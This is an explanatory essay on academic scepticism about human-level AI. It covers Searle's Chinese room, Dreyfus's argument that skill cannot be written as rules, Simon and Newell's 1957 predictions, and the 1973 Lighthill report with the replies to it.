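# Academic scepticism about strong AI, and how driverless cars and other applied systems changed expectations

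## What "strong AI" means, and three ways to doubt it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with making machines do what people need intelligence to do. Its most ambitious goal is strong AI, a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, able to switch between different kinds of problems as a person can. The field's founders in the 1950s thought this goal was within reach, but many of their successors in universities disagreed. From the 1970s, mainstream research shifted to smaller, more specialised problems, and by the 1990s researchers often avoided speaking of human-level machines for fear of looking like dreamers. That reluctance faded slowly, and practical systems such as driverless cars helped greatly to weaken it.

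### Strong AI, narrow AI and AGI

Nearly all the AI of the twentieth century was narrow AI, built for one task or a small family of tasks. Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) gives the usual example of a chess program that cannot solve algebra problems and an algebra program that cannot play chess. A narrow system can still be highly skilled. In a 2005 *Forbes* essay, quoted in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil counted as narrow any machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, and listed programs that diagnosed heart disease and landed aeroplanes. He reserved "strong AI" for a machine with the full range of human intelligence.

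Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the newer name for the same goal. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel explains how the name spread in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable machines and asked friends for a better title than their working one, "Real AI". Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but Goertzel learned of this only later. The editors disliked the term "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else.

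The new name did not come with a test. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction to the field that the computer scientist Pei Wang has maintained since then, gives several readings of the word "general". One requires a machine to solve every problem that people can solve, and another requires it to solve every problem that any computer could. A more modest reading requires only that the machine be able to try any problem that someone can represent to it, with no guarantee of success. A design that suits one of these goals may suit another badly. Wang concludes that any announcement that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a given year, is a personal opinion. This is one reason the disputes of 2026 over such an announcement were so hard to settle.

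### What Searle meant

The philosophical sense of "strong AI" comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle used the term for the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, meaning that it understands and that its program explains how people understand. He distinguished this from "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which he did not object to.

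Searle offered the Chinese room as an argument against that claim. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. Chinese symbols come in, and the person matches them by shape, follows the rules and passes other symbols out. Even if the rules are so good that readers outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, the person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the person lacks, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. Searle's critics in Berkeley replied that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, does understand. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, do all the work mentally and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still not know what any of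 the symbols meant.

That exchange concerns understanding. Searle does not rule out thinking machines, since he regards brains as machines of a kind and holds that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He also grants the machine perfect outward performance from the start, because the argument is meant to show that faultless answers are not enough for understanding. A reader can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect a computer to do every job a person can do by next year. An employer, or a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, is mainly concerned with what the machine does, and the Chinese room gives no reason to doubt what machines can do.

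### Doubts about possibility, method and date

Scepticism about strong AI in the ordinary sense, which concerns ability, takes three forms. *Doubt in principle* is the view that no machine, or no digital computer, could have general intelligence. *Doubt about the method* is the view that general intelligence may be possible but that the current approach (writing more rules, for example) will not produce it. *Doubt about the date* is the view that general intelligence is reachable but far off, perhaps beyond the speaker's lifetime. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, has separate entries for the objections that superintelligence (a machine well beyond the human level) is impossible, that no obvious path leads from current AI to AGI, and that AGI is too far away.

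Doubt in principle and doubt about the date exclude each other, because someone who thinks strong AI is impossible cannot also think it will merely arrive late. Doubt about the method is compatible with almost any date. Someone who thinks the current approach is hopeless may expect a better one to be found soon, or only after a century. The researchers who gathered around the name AGI in the 2000s doubted the method but not the principle. They believed that general intelligence was achievable, but thought that mainstream AI had turned away from it by developing separate solutions to separate problems.

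A sceptic can also doubt only the date. Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that a machine would need about 10 quadrillion calculations a second to do the work of all the brain's regions. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a leading supercomputer of the day, could do 100 trillion, one hundredth of that. He expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020 and, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), expected good models of most of the brain within two decades. A reader who accepted his plan and arithmetic but expected chips to improve more slowly would have disagreed with him only about the date.

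Some scholars still doubt strong AI in principle. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) hold that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. They argue that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, in their view, is the product of a complex system, the living organism in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only in part and for limited purposes. They conclude that no computer, however fast, could have an adequate model of human intelligence to run.

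The technical core of their case is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over many histories at one moment, so a long enough record of the past is a sound guide. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters to show how this can fail. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers is

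½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

a gain of 5 per cent a round. But a single gambler who plays for a long time will see about as many good rounds as bad, and the typical growth per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 per cent. Nearly everyone is ruined while the average grows. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, relies on the assumption that new cases will come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never satisfy that assumption, so good results in training guarantee nothing afterwards.

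An obvious reply is that the brain is a physical object, and that a computer can in principle simulate any physical object. Landgrebe and Smith question that principle, which physicists have conjectured but not proved. They also argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state for a brain, which would mean describing some 10²⁶ interacting particles. They do not claim, however, that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

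This brings their position close to a doubt about method, and Rapaport pressed the point in his reply to the book in which they first made the case. He observes that they repeatedly write that no "known" or "existing" mathematics will serve. To prove impossibility, they would have to show that no other kind of mathematics could exist, and they do not. He also denies that AGI needs such a model. *Simulating* a brain's behaviour means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, which does not require *emulating* the brain by reproducing its inner steps. Human-level intelligence covers a range, since people differ, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. People do not predict their surroundings exactly either, and they get by. That last objection seems to me the most damaging, because it applies even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the mathematics.

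Evidence against one doubt may not affect the others. A missed deadline counts against the forecaster but has no bearing on whether the task can be done. A success refutes anyone who called the task impossible, but if it came from a new technique, a critic of the old one may still have been right. This distinction matters in judging the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that skill cannot be written as rules. Weak evidence of success is also not evidence of impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith point out that in February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped reporting results on a well-known programming test. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They had also found signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. Leaked answers make scores too high, and some of the flawed problems made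 scores too low by rejecting correct solutions, but neither fault shows that a machine could not do the work.

### The promises of 1955 and 1957

The caution of later decades was a reaction to early confidence. On 31 August 1955, four researchers asked for support for a study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Ten men would spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The four researchers thought the main obstacle was less the capacity of the machines than their own inability to write programs that made full use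 of it.

The conjecture rules out any doubt in principle, and it sets no date. The proposers promised less for the summer itself than legend suggests, only a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems. Still, they thought a single summer was long enough to make progress on language or abstraction, and not everyone shared their confidence. According to the reference article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy and Shannon approached Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation for money, but he was unsure that funds would be available for such a visionary project.

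Two years later, on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and he made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech, including Simon's warning that there were still very few successful examples. The best-documented example was Simon and Newell's own program for finding proofs in logic.

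The first prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion by 1967, unless the rules barred it. No computer had become champion by then. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, an online post that reprints all four predictions, says only that this one "arguably" came true, since the title was not at stake.

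Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem, but this did not happen in time. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, but a human had posed the problem. AI systems clearly met the prediction only in the 2020s. Their forecast that critics would accept a computer's compositions as having considerable aesthetic value is harder to judge. Simon could cite a competent judge who found the output of the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois interesting, but that is far short of critical acceptance. In the 1980s and 1990s David Cope's program for imitating Bach and other composers impressed some musicians and annoyed others. There is no agreed date when critics accepted computer compositions, and Simon and Newell did not specify how many would have to.

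The remaining prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, found that even Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which had its own computer, ran no simulations of thought as late as 1969. In an average week of 1965–66 the computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists came to accept the idea of the mind as a computer after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. This was a success for Simon's general outlook but fell short of the prediction, since a psychologist can believe that thought is computation without writing theories as programs.

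When Rapaport and Simon (1998) corresponded about the speech, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again in the same position. He was right that a machine could do what he predicted in chess, but wrong about when. A narrow system, however, might manage chess, theorems or music. Simon also claimed in the speech that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind, which is the claim about strong AI, but he said only that this would happen in the "visible future". In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but by 1985 they were not.

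Some contemporaries objected to the language before any deadline had passed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that in 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to speak of machines that think and create without carefully saying what the words meant. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to people. This committed them to strong AI in Searle's sense as well as the ordinary one, and Searle later quoted a similar statement of theirs as an example of the kind of claim his Chinese room argument was meant to refute.

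An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest that follows unmet promises. The field went through one in the 1970s and another starting in the late 1980s. These winters made many academic researchers unwilling to predict when strong AI would arrive, or even to call it their goal.

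## Hubert Dreyfus's argument that skill cannot be written as rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's ten-year predictions in print two years before they were due. Dreyfus taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a centre of AI research, and had studied Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein. In different ways, all three treated everyday understanding as a practical ability that no set of statements could capture. Dreyfus concluded that programs built from explicit facts and rules would never reach ordinary human competence, however many rules their programmers added.

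### The RAND paper and the chess game

Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to work as a consultant evaluating Newell and Simon's AI research. Dreyfus gave a talk there in August 1964. RAND issued the written version in December 1965, after some hesitation by the manager who had hired him.

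In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the field's promises with its results. He found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in one branch after another. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and the researchers had mainly learned how complicated language is. Dreyfus likened AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He later used the term "first-step fallacy" for this error of taking an easy first success for progress towards the final goal.

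Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers could manage rote association, such as learning nonsense syllables, and simple formal tasks, such as draughts (checkers) and elementary logic. They could handle complex formal tasks, such as chess, only to a small extent. They could not handle everyday activity without fixed rules, including translation and the recognition of distorted patterns. Progress there would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. Dreyfus therefore accepted that some machine might think. He doubted the method, which he defined very broadly as anything a digital computer could do.

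AI researchers were angry. Simon called the paper "garbage" and resented seeing RAND's name on it. Dreyfus remembered that his colleagues in AI dared not be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him because he thought the others were behaving childishly.

The most detailed reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that a beginner could write programs Dreyfus declared impossible. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". In 1967, while a second paper of his was in press, he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT in a game Papert had arranged. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with the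 phrase "even amateur chess" as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time and had made no prediction.

Dreyfus's protest was accurate but did not help him much. He had used the weak play of early programs as evidence that AI was close to a fixed limit. Papert pointed out that if Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, the same kind of evidence could also mislead about translation or vision. If the program was not significant because it was not a world champion, Dreyfus was setting a standard that nearly all people fail.

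*What Computers Can't Do* (1972) grew out of the RAND paper. In the introduction to the third edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described his work since 1965 as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that rule-based AI would fail. Some versions of the argument are much better than others.

### The four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus said the field relied on a single "associationist" assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, determinate steps. By 1972 he had replaced it with four assumptions. He complained that researchers treated each one as an axiom rather than a hypothesis that their programs still had to confirm.

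The *biological assumption* is that the brain works through discrete on-off operations, like the switches in a digital computer. Nerve cells fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but Dreyfus cited research showing that a cell first combines incoming signals of different strengths in a graded way, more like an analogue device. Few AI researchers still held the assumption by the early 1970s. They could give it up with little effect on their work, since a digital computer can approximate a graded process very closely.

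The *psychological assumption* is that the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain is made of. Newell and Simon had tested this by asking people to think aloud while solving logic problems, then comparing the transcripts with the steps of their program, the General Problem Solver. In one comparison they reported five discrepancies. At one point the person seemed to apply two forms of a rule together, while the program applied them one at a time, and at another the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program could not do. Dreyfus replied that Galileo could not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. Few psychological models would meet that standard, but Newell and Simon's evidence fell well short of showing that all thought works like their program.

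An engineer can drop the psychological assumption and still hope to build an intelligent machine, but must still make the *epistemological assumption*, that a formal system can reproduce whatever people know, even if people do not use the system themselves. Dreyfus objected that somebody has to decide when a rule applies and which features of a situation matter to it. If another rule decides this, somebody has to decide how to apply that rule too, and the regress stops in a machine only when the programmer settles the question in advance. People can stop it, he argued, because they are already in a situation and their needs make some things stand out.

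The *ontological assumption* holds that everything in the world relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without the others. Dreyfus countered this with an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where gift exchange is important, someone who immediately returns an identical object has refused the gift, while someone who waits and gives something different has repaid it. A programmer could add conditions about delay and difference, but members of the culture also recognise new kinds of gift and new occasions for giving that no existing list covers.

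### From tacit knowledge to the limits of programs

The argument about skill does not need all of this. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Skilled action depends on tacit knowledge, meaning what people can do without being able to state the rules they follow, and on a sense of what is relevant.
2. Nobody can write these out as a complete list of explicit facts and rules.
3. The AI programs of the day could use only the facts and rules that programmers had made explicit.
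4. Those programs therefore could not match skilled people in everyday situations.

Dreyfus supported his point about the role of relevance with Simon's own records of a chess player thinking aloud. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then starts working through moves one by one. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player probably did not find the piece by checking everything. Dreyfus thought that a dim awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to it. He asked why, if a fast unconscious search had found the piece, the player would switch to a slow conscious one at exactly that moment.

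Dreyfus used an example from horse racing to argue that nobody can list the relevant facts. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. A program would never finish if it examined every such possibility, but it would sometimes miss the decisive fact if it ignored them. Dreyfus argued that people leave these possibilities in the background until one matters.

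Dreyfus's description of the programs was fair. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, a 1960s program that solved algebra problems written in simple English, treated the word "times" as a multiplication sign wherever it appeared. Dreyfus, quoting Bobrow's own account, noted that it would read "the number of times I went to the movies" as the product of "number of" and "I went to the movies". Bobrow could have added a rule for that phrase, but he would have had to foresee other such phrases too.

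### How a novice driver becomes an expert

Hubert Dreyfus thought his argument lacked an account of how people acquire skills, and his brother Stuart supplied one. They often illustrated it with chess, but in *Mind Over Machine* (1986) and later papers they also used driving.

A novice driver learns rules based on features that anyone can recognise without experience. For example, the driver learns to change into second gear when the speedometer shows ten miles an hour, and to keep a set distance from the car in front at each speed. These rules get the car moving, but they take no account of steep hills or dense traffic. With some practice, the driver becomes an advanced beginner and also listens to the engine, changing up when it seems to race and down when it seems to strain. An instructor can demonstrate those sounds but cannot define them well enough for someone who has never heard an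 engine.

A competent driver has too many such cues to attend to and copes by choosing a goal. On a curved motorway exit ramp, the driver weighs the speed, the road surface and the need to hurry, decides that the car is going too fast, and then chooses between easing off the accelerator and braking. A proficient driver on a wet bend immediately feels that the speed is wrong but still has to decide what to do about it. An expert eases off the accelerator or brakes by the right amount without comparing options.

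The brothers concluded that experts no longer use the rules they followed as novices. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum held that people go on following such rules unconsciously, as when they tie their shoelaces. Dreyfus answered that this is like supposing that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. His reply shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter, because experts cannot observe how their own brains work. An expert driver might be running through thousands of rules without knowing it, just as a person looking at a clear blue sky, in Papert's earlier example, sees no sign of the separate receptors in the retina.

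For a programmer, however, it makes little difference whether a specialist's rules are unconscious or do not exist, because an interviewer cannot collect them in either case. This mattered in the 1980s, when companies and universities were building expert systems, programs whose rules came largely from interviews with specialists. Dreyfus quoted a team at Rockefeller University and Cornell's medical college that had spent years on a program to diagnose blood diseases. The team gave up, reporting that doctors recognise patterns readily but are "unable to spell out in detail how they do it". Economists later applied the same reasoning to driving and concluded that computers would not soon take it over.

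### What the argument shows about rules

The argument fails as a proof of impossibility, and by 1992 Dreyfus agreed that nobody had such a proof. Programmers have not managed to list the relevant facts, but that does not mean they never could. Papert complained that Dreyfus repeatedly took the failure of one algorithm as a sign that no algorithm would work. He also found a flaw in the racing example. A machine that ignores goldenrod will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will every other bettor. Dreyfus needed to show that machines do worse overall to establish that they have a special weakness.

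Chess exposes a further gap. Dreyfus thought a computer could search draughts deeply enough to play well, whereas in chess it met a combinatorial explosion, a growth in possibilities that soon outruns any machine. Papert put plausible numbers on the difference, about 7 legal moves in a typical draughts position and 30 in chess. Looking ahead *n* moves means examining 7ⁿ or 30ⁿ sequences. For six moves that is

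7⁶ = 117,649 and 30⁶ = 729,000,000.

The gap is large but quantitative, so faster machines and better ways of discarding bad moves can narrow it. Deep Blue eventually beat Kasparov largely by searching, without needing a grandmaster's sense of the board. A program can therefore sometimes match a skill without the knowledge that people use for it.

That route works only if the rules of the game fix in advance everything that can happen. No rules do this for streets or conversations, and Dreyfus's forecasts were much better there. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1982 he called it one of the hardest problems that science had ever undertaken. The boldest attempt to prove Dreyfus wrong was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down the millions of things that people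 take for granted. Lenat gave it a 60 per cent chance of success. Dreyfus predicted that the hope behind it would be abandoned by the end of the century. He argued that each added fact makes the relevant ones harder for a program to find, whereas people who know more about a situation usually find them faster. Cyc's staff kept adding to it for decades, but it did not produce general common sense.

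### Machines that learn from examples

The premise about explicit rules does not hold for a machine that learns. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the examples produce the right outputs. The computer still follows exact instructions, but they are for doing arithmetic on connection strengths, so nobody has to write down what a straining engine sounds like. In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the rule-based and neural schools as rivals from early on, one relying on logic and the other on statistics.

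Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed the revival of neural networks in the 1980s, partly because it answered critics who had asked what could produce skilled behaviour if rules did not. Hubert pointed to NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Its first attempts sounded like noise, but after many hours of training, native speakers could easily understand it. When training runs began from different connection strengths, researchers found no consistent set of higher-level features in the network's inner units. He took this as evidence that a system can acquire a skill without first working out a theory of it.

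Yet Dreyfus expected neural networks to fail as well. The approach, he wrote, was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". His main worry was whether networks could generalise from training examples to new cases. He told a story, probably apocryphal, of an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks in a forest. It failed on new pictures because the original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows. Every set of examples fits many patterns, and Dreyfus thought that a network would have to share much of a human being's body, needs and culture to settle on the patterns people care about.

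Dreyfus was more favourable to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from a signal of success or failure. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. Dreyfus called the method "a small step in the right direction". But he argued that a program that kept statistics on every combination of features that might matter would again face exponential growth, and that nobody could write the rule that scores each action in everyday life. He thought substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because the brain could store more statistical information than any foreseeable computer.

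This doubt concerned both the method and the date, and the part about method has not held up. Networks trained on far more data, with far more connections, learned to generalise well enough to recognise images, translate and converse. Papert had seen the weakness in 1968, when he objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade and never asked what a computer a million times larger might do. Papert did not predict the success of neural networks, though, and the following year he and Minsky published a book on the limits of the simplest kind.

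Language models, networks trained to predict text, also refute the broad claim of 1965. They run on digital computers and translate natural languages, a task Dreyfus had placed in the closed area. They also handle sentences he used against Lenat in 1992: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know that "it" means the dog, but would mean the window if the second sentence were "She smashed it." Dreyfus thought understanding such sentences draws on the ability to imagine wanting things and moving around obstacles. In a television debate, his opponents had cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and unable to read braille with her hands, and had acquired common sense from books other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, feelings and a social life. A language model trained only on text has none of these, yet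 it resolves the pronoun. However, people with bodies wrote the text, so their experience may have entered the model second-hand.

Some of Dreyfus's successors now make a different objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, avoids the problem of explicit rules, and that current designs appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified. It objects that a model calculates which words bear on one another, whereas a person cares about the outcome. On this view, current AI handles uncertainty, which is a matter of probabilities, but not ambiguity, which calls for judgement by someone with a stake in the answer. If having a stake is part of the definition of judgement, the objection is close to Searle's and sets no limit on performance. To establish such a limit, its defenders would have to name a task that a system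 without stakes cannot do.

Other writers now cite the 1965 paper itself as a forecast of present-day AI's difficulties. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* compares the tone of this rediscovery to a conspiracy theory and recalls Papert's rebuttal. The suspicion is reasonable, because Dreyfus's best argument in 1965 was that programmers could not write down what skilled people know, and nobody who trains a language model tries to. His 1992 warning that a network may learn to recognise shadows instead of tanks is much more relevant to today's systems.

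## The Lighthill report of 1973

Dreyfus angered AI researchers but had no say in their budgets. The next well-known critic, Sir James Lighthill, wrote at the request of a funder. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC), the main source of public money for university research in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh also wanted a PDP-10, the American computer that most US AI laboratories used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill to survey the field to help decide which requests to support.

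Lighthill finished the survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year with comments from four other scientists. In *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) disagree about whether AI is a single subject. Lighthill thought it was not, and wrote that a program with general problem-solving ability seemed "as remote as ever".

### A survey by an outsider

Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluid dynamics, including how moving air generates sound. He had never worked on AI. The council wanted someone outside the field who knew research that combined mathematics, engineering and biology. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and called the result a "highly personal view". The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, reports from Lighthill's papers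 that he worked 39 whole days and charged £491.40.

Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the survey was less independent than it appeared. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong and mentions worries within the council about cost. The steer is a good reason to check Lighthill's arguments, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

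### Automation, the brain and the bridge between them

Lighthill divided AI research into three categories by long-term purpose. Category A, *advanced automation*, aimed to replace people with machines in specific tasks such as reading printed characters, recognising speech, translating, assembling products and proving theorems. In Category C, the *computer-based study of the central nervous system*, researchers built models of parts of the brain, or of abilities such as memory and language, and compared them with experimental data.

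The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, so a program that stacked imaginary blocks counted as one. He thought such work could be justified mainly by what it contributed to A and C. If it contributed little, AI was two separate subjects, one belonging with engineering and the other with biology and psychology. The boundaries were not easy to apply. McCarthy, reviewing the report, took computer chess to be in A, while Michie correctly understood that Lighthill had put it in B.

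Lighthill judged the work in categories A and C sound but disappointing. In category A, automation researchers had to compete with conventional engineering, which had already produced an automatic landing system for aircraft that outperformed human pilots. The British authorities had certified it only after seeing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. By comparison, speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits, and handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach". One of the best results was DENDRAL, a program that inferred molecular structure from mass spectrometer output. Lighthill attributed its success to the large amount of detailed chemistry programmed into it. In category C, computer models had helped psychologists reject theories that could not be made to work.

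Lighthill judged category B a failure. Engineers had found it extremely hard to give a robot even the coordination that an octopus can learn, and general problem-solving programs did badly on actual problems. After some twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player. He also suggested, tentatively, that men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

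Lighthill greatly admired one recent exception, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss a table-top of coloured blocks in ordinary English, obey commands to move them and query any command that was ambiguous. But a large computer with very sophisticated software could only just keep up a slow conversation about the blocks, and Lighthill expected the method to fail on any much wider subject.

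### The combinatorial explosion

As a mathematician, Lighthill singled out one general cause for these disappointments, the failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. Papert had illustrated the explosion with 30 legal moves a turn in chess, and 35 is another common estimate. At 35, counting each player's turn separately, the number of final positions is

35⁴ = 1,500,625 for four moves ahead, and

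35⁸ = 2,251,875,390,625 for eight.

A computer that examined a million positions per second would need 1.5 seconds for the first search and 26 days for the second. Making it 35 times faster would let it look only one move further ahead in the same time. This is why Lighthill said that the explosion quickly cancelled out the advantages of more powerful computers.

A *heuristic*, in the usual sense, is a rule of thumb that reduces the search. If a chess program considers only the five most promising moves at each turn, looking eight moves ahead takes only 5⁸ = 390,625 final positions, but the program may discard the best move. Another technique, *alpha-beta pruning*, saves work without that risk. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move would let the opponent win a queen for nothing. It can drop the second move at once, because the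 exact size of the loss does not matter. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs only about 3 million of the 2.25 trillion positions to reach the same decision as a full search.

Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he used the word in a narrower sense, to describe programs that stored a large amount of human experience with the kind of problem being solved. A chess program's main heuristic was its evaluation function, a formula that scored a position by adding up features such as the safety of the king, each weighted by human experts. He argued that people supplied the intelligence in such programs, while the computer supplied speed and reliability.

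Lighthill argued that general-purpose programs faced too large a search unless they were given specialist knowledge, and that a program with such knowledge worked only in the area its programmers had studied. Simply adding knowledge of every subject would not solve the problem, because the number of ways to combine facts grows much faster than the number of facts. A hundred facts form 161,700 different groups of three, while a thousand facts form 166,167,000. Ten times as much knowledge therefore gives the program about a thousand times as many combinations to consider, and the number grows even faster for larger groups. Dreyfus later made a similar objection to Cyc.

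Sutherland thought it irrelevant that people had supplied the heuristics, since finding out how to express and use them was a scientific problem in itself. He considered the rest of the argument "almost an act of faith", because nobody yet knew how far good heuristics could make a large store of knowledge manageable. He conceded that he saw no prospect yet of making a program create its own heuristics.

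Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, nevertheless cited one general principle that AI researchers had found. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had proved that their search method always finds the shortest route through a network if the program's estimate of the distance still to go never exceeds the true distance. On a road map, the straight-line distance meets that condition, and using it requires no expert knowledge of the area. The theorem is a counterexample to Lighthill's suggestion that useful heuristics always depend on stored human experience. Needham doubted that researchers would find many more principles like it.

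### McCarthy, Michie and the televised debate

John McCarthy, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal and now ran Stanford's AI laboratory, objected to Lighthill's categories. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974) held that AI had its own scientific aim, which was to study how information and problem-solving are structured, whatever the application and whether the solver is an animal or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill recognised only practical uses and brain science, so he had no category for this study and would naturally find little to justify it.

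He also disputed the technical charge, writing that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, although some had briefly been over-optimistic about general methods for proving theorems. Lighthill's account of chess was out of date. Like him, the first programmers had expected the evaluation function to matter most, but experiments showed that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered more, because programs usually lost by failing to examine the right one.

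McCarthy acknowledged that the field had problems. He complained that too many researchers made a computer do something new and published it without explaining the mechanism, a fault he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He judged AI only moderately successful, progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical sciences. He had bet the chess master David Levy £250 that programs would surpass amateur play by 1978, and lost when Levy beat the best program that year.

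Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's longest-established AI group, at Edinburgh, had more at stake. He made forecasts about the field and had recently polled computer scientists on when human-level machines would arrive. In his comment on Lighthill's report, Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, although the United States spent at least twenty times as much effort on AI as Britain did. Lighthill listed McCarthy and Minsky as sources only because he had read their work. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robots.

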